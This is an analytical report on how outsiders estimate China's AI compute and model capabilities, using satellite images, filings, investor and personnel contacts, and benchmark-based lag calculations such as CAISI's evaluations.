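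Analysts can more easily judge whether a data center is running. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" around fans that had moved while the satellite was taking the picture. At Zhangbei, Epoch AI noticed snow in the fan holes of some chillers. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were probably off. These clues show activity only at the moment of the image, and commercial images can be months apart. Epoch AI had only two sharp images of Zhangbei, the later from December 2025. Even a working site typically averages 60% to 80% of its power capacity.

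Satellite images are least useful for identifying who uses a data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger, and names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, but labels both guesses "speculative". VNET, which operates the building, has said only that the campus is geared toward large language models and handles training-related requests.

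Satellite images also don't show whether chips are training a model or answering users. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only to run its models, according to people cited by TechNode (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would match all the computing power running at Horinger. A forecaster who assumed that DeepSeek would train on them could badly overestimate its next model.

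### Approvals, tenders and company filings

Chinese local governments and companies publish documents that can fill some of these gaps:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval | Who plans to build, where, and sometimes with which chips | Whether the owner obtained the chips |
| Completion filing | When a building is ready for equipment | When the servers start work |
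| Tender | The type and quantity of equipment a buyer wants | Whether the supplier delivered, and often where |
| Prospectus or annual report | Spending on computing, or revenue from selling chips | Where the chips are and what they compute |
| Company announcement | The site's name, partners and planned size | How much of the plan exists |

Local approvals can reveal plans to use banned chips. Bloomberg found that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved plans to put more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s in 39 data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The plans called for almost as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, so the developers may well have had no realistic way to get them. The approvals are better evidence that developers expected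 to get banned chips than that they had them.

Local records made the estimate for Horinger more timely. A government announcement in September 2026 said that one building had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers and now expects the building to start operating in late December. Another building, still under construction, can reportedly hold 100,000 AI accelerator cards and will use Huawei's Ascend 950. This information let Epoch AI estimate that building's compute before there was a finished roof to photograph.

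Tenders can list the type and quantity of chips, but the unit of quantity can be ambiguous. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, specified 776 Ascend nodes in its procurement for 2026 and 2027, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*. That is about 6,200 chips if a node is an eight-chip server, but about 298,000 if it is one of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix systems.

Prospectuses are among the more reliable documents because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the chip designer Moore Threads did so before listing in Shanghai in December 2025. A developer that reports spending $200 million a year on rented computing could rent about 11,400 chips all year at $2 per chip-hour, or 15,200 at $1.50. An analyst can estimate how many chips a designer has sold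 by dividing its revenue by a typical price per chip, as with Nvidia.

The largest companies reveal less. The biggest tenant of China's data centers files no 10-K, the annual report that US-listed American companies must publish, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips, is also unlisted, so it has no prospectus.

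Announcements tend to exaggerate. In August 2026 the green-technology company Envision said its campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, had entered operation. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called it the country's largest AI computing park, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, about 12 times the power in use at Horinger. But three months later, Cottier and Bye reported on their search of China's main data center hubs and named only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of them Envision's. Either very little of the campus was running or they missed it. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* also describes fraud in the leasing of computing power, which is another reason to check claims against photographs.

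### The supercomputer dataset and its gaps

Before satellite trackers, the best public source was a dataset of announced AI supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for every system since 2019 with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one at the time. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day periods, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They also used published lists, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong.

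Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset captured only 10% to 20% of computing performance in China, about the same share as for the United States.

The dataset included only about 2% of Nvidia's A800s, H800s and H20s, the chips that big Chinese internet companies largely relied on, so it probably missed most of those companies' compute. It probably did better on publicly funded computing centers, whose operators have more reason to publicize them. Its list of Chinese systems is therefore a poor guide to who has the most chips.

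The 10% to 20% figure may be too high because it depends on IDC's estimate of China's total computing capacity. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that IDC projected 1,037 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic for the end of 2025. An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop, so this is roughly 1.05 million H100-equivalents, about half the 2 million that Epoch AI's chip estimates imply. If IDC's earlier totals were also half the true figure, the dataset covered only 5% to 10%.

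According to Pilz and colleagues, many Chinese data center announcements omit the type and number of chips. Some give a single total for several sites, and others count server racks instead of chips. Still others give a computing speed without the numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a center that announces 1,000 petaflops could have the equivalent of 1,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, or 500 if it is for 8-bit.

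The same confusion can distort national comparisons. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calculates that the leading American AI labs would have 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as the 2025 target for China's national computing network. It counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, about four times the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the Chinese target is for 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio falls to about seven.

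### How well newer trackers cover China

Epoch AI last updated its database of GPU clusters, which includes this dataset, in March 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. Its newer satellite tracker began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. By late November 2026 it covered 99 sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%.

China's share of the tracker is small. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch AI's data, listed three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of open-source verification. Horinger, Zhangbei and Bayin together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Huawei's data center in Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think has at least roughly as much computing power as Horinger, brings the total to around 320,000. That is 16% of Epoch AI's figure of 2 million for China at the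 end of 2025, and a smaller share of what China has now. On this rough calculation, satellites have not yet given the public a much larger sample of Chinese compute than Google searches did. But the sites in the sample are much better documented, with dated images and explicit error ranges.

Other trackers have looked more widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also follows construction, and gentic.news reports that it found 37 new sites, six of them in China. Everlyn and colleagues have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They say that earlier published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their total doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis sells the building-level data, so a chipmaker or a government department can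 pay for a much fuller picture than the public gets.

### Deliberate concealment

Chinese organizations have already withdrawn from one public record, the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's supercomputers. In the years before 2022, Chinese announcements of new machines frequently led to US sanctions on the companies and computing centers involved. China stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid more scrutiny and sanctions.

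Because of the withdrawal, outsiders lost some information about AI. Pilz and colleagues had been able to work out how many chips a listed machine contained by dividing its reported accelerator cores by the cores per chip. But the Top500 was never a good measure of AI compute, since it tests 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use, and cloud companies rarely submit their machines.

Pilz and colleagues also looked for a wider increase in secrecy. They added fewer Chinese systems to their dataset for 2021 and 2022 than for earlier years, which fits with owners having become more cautious. The decline began before the US restricted AI chips in October 2022, so those controls can't have started it. The number rose again in 2024, and the dataset's share of IDC's total stayed between 10% and 20% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024. They conclude that Chinese owners may have become more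 secretive but that this didn't reduce the dataset's coverage. However, the share would have looked just as stable if owners had also hidden systems from IDC.

There is some evidence that publicity destroys sources. Pilz and colleagues left their method of finding Chinese systems out of the published paper because Chinese websites had removed material, or served malware in its place, after public reports cited the sites.

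*Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that Beijing has strategic reasons to hide much more. A weaker power benefits if its rival can't judge its strengths or weaknesses. China could put a large cluster of chips in an aluminum smelter or an industrial park near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention. It could also announce modest targets as a distraction. The CSIS paper suggests that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years late. However, the paper is predicting what a Chinese planner would do, and it gives no example of a hidden AI data center.

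Chinese local governments and companies still publicize their data centers. Ulanqab issued a three-year plan for AI computing in 2025 and advertises itself as "fertile land for tokens", according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in North China became an AI powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek all have computing infrastructure there, and Alibaba's cloud business operates nearly half of the city's data centers. In November, journalists from the Singapore broadcaster CNA visited and reported on the boom in *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026). Cities publicize data centers to attract investment, landlords do so to attract tenants, and companies that sell shares have to tell investors how they spend money. Chinese institutions lost little by leaving the Top500 list of supercomputers, but it would be much more disruptive to stop publishing tenders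 and prospectuses.

Officials could more easily hide the most useful details. A local government can announce a data center without naming Nvidia in the approval, and a listed company can report its spending on servers without saying which chips it bought. Outsiders would still know about the building, but the H20 and Ascend examples show how far they could misjudge its compute.

Ulanqab's openness is also weak evidence about sites that nobody advertises, because most searches begin with an announcement or a news report. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend chips would need about 150 megawatts, which would be hard to notice in national electricity use. China's average load is around 1,200 gigawatts (Epoch AI, 2025), so the cluster would add roughly one part in 8,000. Cooling would be harder to disguise, although some of Amazon's data centers hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious fans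 outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

Converting an existing factory would also remove the early warning that outsiders get from watching a new building go up. Comparing the number of chips Huawei has sold with the number outsiders can locate would not reveal the cluster, because the known sites hold such a small share of China's chips that another 100,000 missing ones would not stand out.

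## What engineers, researchers and investors used to report

Order books and satellite images can show how many chips a company has, but not whether its engineers can get them to work. In August 2025, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping on site, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. The reported failure is important evidence of how useful Ascend chips are to developers.

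People who work with Chinese companies, or invest in them, learn through their jobs which projects are in trouble, how a laboratory divides its chips among teams, which researchers are in demand and what the managers worry about. They can be wrong, and many have promised to keep what they know confidential. Hardly anyone has measured how much they pass on, so most of the evidence about this source of information is anecdotal.

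### American staff in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022, BIS announced that "U.S. persons" would need a license to support the development or production of certain chips in China (BIS, 2022). The requirement took effect on October 12 and applied to American citizens wherever they were, according to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*. It therefore covered American engineers at advanced Chinese factories even if they handled no American technology.

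Within days, the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, the Wall Street Journal reported. It also counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. BIS did not issue guidance on which facilities and activities the rule covered until October 28 (summarized in JD Supra, 2022), so cautious companies had reason to pull out more people than the rule required. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, but the companies themselves still needed licenses.

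Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the withdrawal of staff "drastically reduced the visibility" of industry into Chinese chipmaking and toolmaking. In an earlier article for The Wire China, Triolo wrote that companies with continued access to the factories that use their tools learn mainly about industry trends and what customers need. This is plausible, since the same visits showed toolmakers which machines were running. But Triolo gives no figures or examples, argues for looser controls, and works for a consultancy that advises semiconductor companies.

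SMIC's 7-nanometer chips are a reason to doubt that engineers' visits to Chinese factories kept the West well informed. If Allen's date is right, SMIC was making the chips more than a year before the rule, when American toolmakers could still send people into Chinese factories, yet the Mate 60 Pro came as a surprise. Either the visiting engineers had not noticed the chips, or what they noticed had not reached the people who were surprised.

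### Western laboratories in China

Western companies' research laboratories in China gave their owners a different kind of knowledge, mostly about people. Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, now Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Tang Xiaoou, a founder of the AI company SenseTime, both worked there. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted papers that companies and universities wrote together for leading AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia had 612, more than any other company laboratory in the study. Alibaba had 544, and Microsoft's other research groups had 407. A laboratory that wrote so many papers with universities would have known a large share of China's promising AI students before Chinese developers hired them.

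Several of these laboratories have since shrunk or closed:

- In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was moving some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to a new laboratory in Vancouver.
- In May 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft asked 700 to 800 cloud and AI staff in China to consider relocating abroad.
- In August 2024 IBM said it was closing its research and development operations in China, which affected more than 1,000 employees.
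- In July 2025 Amazon closed the AI laboratory in Shanghai that its cloud business had opened in 2018.

These cuts are well documented, but the loss of information is harder to establish. A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory knew students and professors, and might hear gossip from friends at ByteDance, but had no access to ByteDance's training runs. The laboratories were also losing touch with the most sensitive work before they shrank. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had barred its researchers in China from working on quantum computing and facial recognition. Staff who leave a closed laboratory often join Chinese companies, so their former manager in Seattle may have better contacts than before, at least for a few years.

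### Investors

A venture investor sees a start-up's accounts before putting in money, and often gets regular reports or a board seat afterwards. The investor can learn how many months of cash are left, how much the company spends on renting chips, and which product is late. Founders have a reason to exaggerate their prospects, but an investor who looks at several competing start-ups can compare what their founders say about one another's companies.

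Foreign investors now have fewer such opportunities. Deals that included them peaked at 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook. The share has since been as low as 3.7%. It was 7.1% in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's summary of the analysis, *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*. The market had also shrunk by then, from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10.5 billion.

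How much foreigners learn from investing depends more on the number of deals they join than on the value of those deals, because a small investor can read the same accounts as a large one. PitchBook recorded 1,013 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Foreigners took part in fewer than 3% of them, or at most about 30, and only some of those investors were American.

US rules can explain only part of the decline. American venture investment in China fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Asia Economy, but the US government did not restrict such investment until 2025. Osawa reported in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* that Americans had stopped putting money into Chinese funds by June 2023, when Sequoia Capital, a leading venture firm, split off its China business. By the first quarter of 2025, American investors supplied under 2% of the venture money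 going to Chinese technology companies, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). That share would be less than $140 million.

Under the restrictions that took effect on January 2, 2025, Americans could not invest in a Chinese AI company whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train. If training took between 10^23 and 10^25, they generally could invest but had to notify the Treasury Department. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six times the 37 billion parameters active at once, times 14.8 trillion words or word fragments of training text). An American could therefore have bought a stake in DeepSeek in January 2025 by notifying the Treasury, unless the company was building for military or surveillance use.

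These notifications gave the government a new source of information. The US Treasury received roughly 100 of them for the chip and AI industries in about 21 months, or about 57 a year, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is more than one would expect from PitchBook's figures, perhaps because the notifications include chip companies and several investors can report the same deal.

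The Treasury would lose most of this information about AI under a rule it proposed on October 22, 2026. The rule would ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says comments are due on December 7 and that the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The Treasury would learn more about ordinary chipmaking, because investors would have to report deals with companies that make or package less sensitive chips. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by requiring reports on biotechnology deals, so that officials could learn about the field before banning anything, but the Treasury proposed broad bans there too.

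The Treasury's proposed rule exempts deals of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). American funds could probably still buy shares in Zhipu or MiniMax in Hong Kong, but a small shareholder in a listed company has to rely on the same published accounts as everyone else.

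Beijing has also been restricting American investment. In April 2026 Chinese agencies told several private technology companies, including the model developer Moonshot AI, to reject American capital unless the government approved it, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters names another developer, StepFun, and reports that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance. The guidance followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. If both governments keep to these policies, Americans will acquire almost no new private stakes in Chinese model developers after March, whichever version of the rule the Treasury adopts.

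### Consultants and databases

Foreign companies without their own contacts in China could pay for them. Due-diligence firms looked up a company's owners in public registers and interviewed former employees. Expert networks sold clients hour-long phone calls with industry insiders, such as an engineer who had recently left a chip factory.

Chinese authorities moved against this business in the spring of 2023. In March they raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, a consultancy. In May state television showed officers searching Capvision, a large expert network, and accused foreign clients of using such firms to obtain state secrets. A broader counter-espionage law took effect on July 1. It covers documents and data "related to national security",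 a phrase so vague that an engineer might hesitate to discuss yields with a stranger.

Foreigners lost access to databases at the same time. On April 1, 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, ended their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Dissertations can reveal more about AI research than journal articles, because students often describe their equipment and failed experiments at length. Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign clients details from company registers.

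The Wall Street Journal reported that American research helped provoke the restrictions, particularly reports on Chinese military AI by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If so, this was another case of analysts losing access to a source by publicizing it. The restrictions were not complete, and the Jamestown Foundation could still study military procurement records in 2025. Nobody has published a count of the AI projects that analysts abandoned for lack of data. Consultants who complain about the crackdown are also describing damage to their own business.

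### Travel, visas and careers

Chinese AI researchers used to meet foreign colleagues at conferences, on visits and over dinner, but Beijing has begun to decide which of them may travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the controls began at DeepSeek and that companies now ask senior researchers to hand over their passports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on May 26 that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that academics and managers of state companies have faced such controls for years, but that extending them to private AI companies is new. China also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

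In late September the travel approval requirement began to cover the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). This gives those executives another reason to be careful when they talk with foreigners.

All these reports rest on anonymous sources, and none gives the number of people covered. The published law is narrower than the controls they describe. A State Council regulation that took effect on September 15 lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, treats the regulation as the legal basis for the wider controls. But Song and Guan (2026),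 lawyers who analyzed the text, say the authorities may not hold someone back solely because of occupation or employer. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must have some other legal basis or none. As of November 6, Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the new power.

The regulation may still discourage contact. It also applies to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to Kyodo, as reported in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. Song and Guan advise employers to keep written records of what technical staff may discuss abroad, and to consider whether a conversation could count as exporting technology. The Jerusalem Post reports that separate rules on investment abroad forbid companies in sensitive sectors from transferring staff across borders without approval.

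American visa policy has had a similar effect, though less consistently. Chinese students who are kept out of American universities don't have classmates there to call after they join companies such as Moonshot. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion strategy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

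Career studies suggest that fewer of China's best AI researchers now have ties to the West. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that the share of top-tier researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. In 2025, researchers at the Hoover Institution examined the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

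Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. They can read Chinese papers and chat groups, and many know people at Chinese laboratories. But these are mostly people of their own generation, while DeepSeek hires many recent graduates.

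### Papers, conferences and interviews

Chinese researchers still publish a great deal about their work. China's share of the world's AI publications rose from less than 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The number of papers is a poor measure of their frankness, but some are very frank. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model has a section on methods that didn't work, which outsiders would expect to learn about only from an insider. In a revised version, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek added that R1's reinforcement-learning stage had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s.

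Executives also discuss their problems publicly. In a 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Both had reasons to claim a shortage of chips, and companies rarely announce that a current training run is failing. Public statements are therefore more useful for learning about past failures and general worries than about current failures.

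Coauthorship is the one form of contact that outsiders can measure well. The number of AI papers coauthored by Chinese and American researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The same study finds that international papers made up a falling share of machine-learning research from 2020 to 2024, and links this to less collaboration between the two countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Chinese and American researchers worked together less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and that the gap widened. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Japan, Canada and France built stronger ties with both.

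The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors can fall without any loss of contact. If Chinese researchers write 1,000 papers with foreigners every year while their total output grows from 4,000 to 8,000, the share halves. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) attributes much of the decline to this kind of growth in research inside China. Between 2018 and 2022, the share fell in all 20 fields the study examined, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If fear of technology controls had been the main cause, the share should have fallen most in engineering.

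Coauthorship data also cover the wrong people for some purposes. Two professors who write together about image recognition may know nothing about how ByteDance trains its largest model, and the engineers who do know rarely write papers with Americans.

This openness could end quickly. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). If the government restricted the models, it would probably then consider restricting the technical reports that explain how to build them.

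### How much reached forecasters and governments

Very little of what engineers and investors learned appears in public forecasts. The main exception is the semiconductor trade. SemiAnalysis's estimates of DeepSeek's chips and Huawei's production rely partly on industry sources, and most other public estimates draw on SemiAnalysis. A few well-connected people talking to one firm can therefore shape what others believe, and if those people lose touch with China, several apparently separate estimates will all become less accurate. Governments could ask toolmakers and investors directly, but the public record doesn't show how often they did.

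DeepSeek's rise suggests that outsiders often failed to use the information they had. An interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was available in Chinese from July 2024, and ChinaTalk published an English translation that November. In December, DeepSeek released V3 with a report that gave its training cost. Yet on January 27, 2025, after the release of R1, investors were alarmed by how cheaply a Chinese company could train a good model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Better contacts in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, would not have helped investors who had not read the V3 report.

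## Measuring Chinese models by testing them

Outsiders depend less on trade to judge Chinese models than to count chips, because many of the leading models are open-weight. A tester needs a downloaded copy, enough chips to run it and a set of questions. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended but didn't need the company's cooperation (CAISI, 2026).

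Running the largest models is expensive. On November 4, Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, as 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An Nvidia H200 GPU has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so even the compressed version won't fit on a server with eight of these GPUs. Smaller research groups can instead pay a company that hosts the model.

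### How to calculate a capability lag

Testers give American and Chinese models the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and combine the results into one score per model. They then look up when a US model first reached the Chinese model's score:

*lag = date of comparison − date when a US model first reached the same score*

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level around September 1. The lag depends on which date one subtracts that from:

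| Date of comparison | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| October 23, when Moonshot launched the model | 52 days |
| November 4, when it published the weights | 64 days |
| December 3, the date of Raschka's comparison | 93 days |

The lag at launch indicates how quickly Moonshot caught up with a given US model. The December figure indicates how long ago US models reached the abilities of the best open-weight model, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out.

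Analysts also differ on which US date to use. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It counts from the last day on which the leading US model was no better than the Chinese one. On April 7, 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on August 7, 2025. Counting from that date, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. But no US model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on November 18, so by Epoch AI's rule GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind.

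Small errors in the scores can also change the lag a lot. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That score puts it five months behind. At the bottom of the range it would be eight months behind, and at the top it would beat GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. The lag is probably less uncertain than this range suggests, because an error that raises or lowers every model's score together doesn't affect it.

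### The latest estimates

Most recent estimates fall between two and eight months:

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | April 2026 | 8 months |
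| Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects | Kimi K3 and leading US models | July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and leading closed models | December 2026 | 3 months |

Comparing open and closed models is a fair substitute for comparing China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The substitute would be misleading if China's best model were closed, or if an American company published the best open-weight model. In December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi was.

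The estimates for spring 2026 differ partly because of how the lag is calculated. Epoch AI's estimate of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. The US frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. But the frontier was nearly flat from August to November 2025 and then climbed 8 points in five months, so a model at GPT-5's level was many points behind even though the frontier had passed that level fairly recently. CAISI counted from GPT-5's release, at the start of the flat period, which may partly explain why its estimate is longer.

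The lag also varies by skill. In July, Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), ahead of Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90%. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GLM-5.3's cybersecurity skills slightly below those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

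Kimi K3.1 Pro's rankings vary in the same way. It came fourth among all models on Artificial Analysis's main index when it launched, but 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 real user sessions.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June and called that a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, also "the lowest on record". These figures can't all measure the same thing, because June's record low is more than double the April figure.

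Percentage differences between scores also depend on where the scale starts. GLM-5.1's score on Epoch AI's index is 5% below GPT-5.5's. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 14%, although neither model had changed. Expressing the gap as a lag in months avoids this problem.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI calculates a model's overall ability with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. The method estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is:

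*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

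A single number conceals large differences between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
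| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

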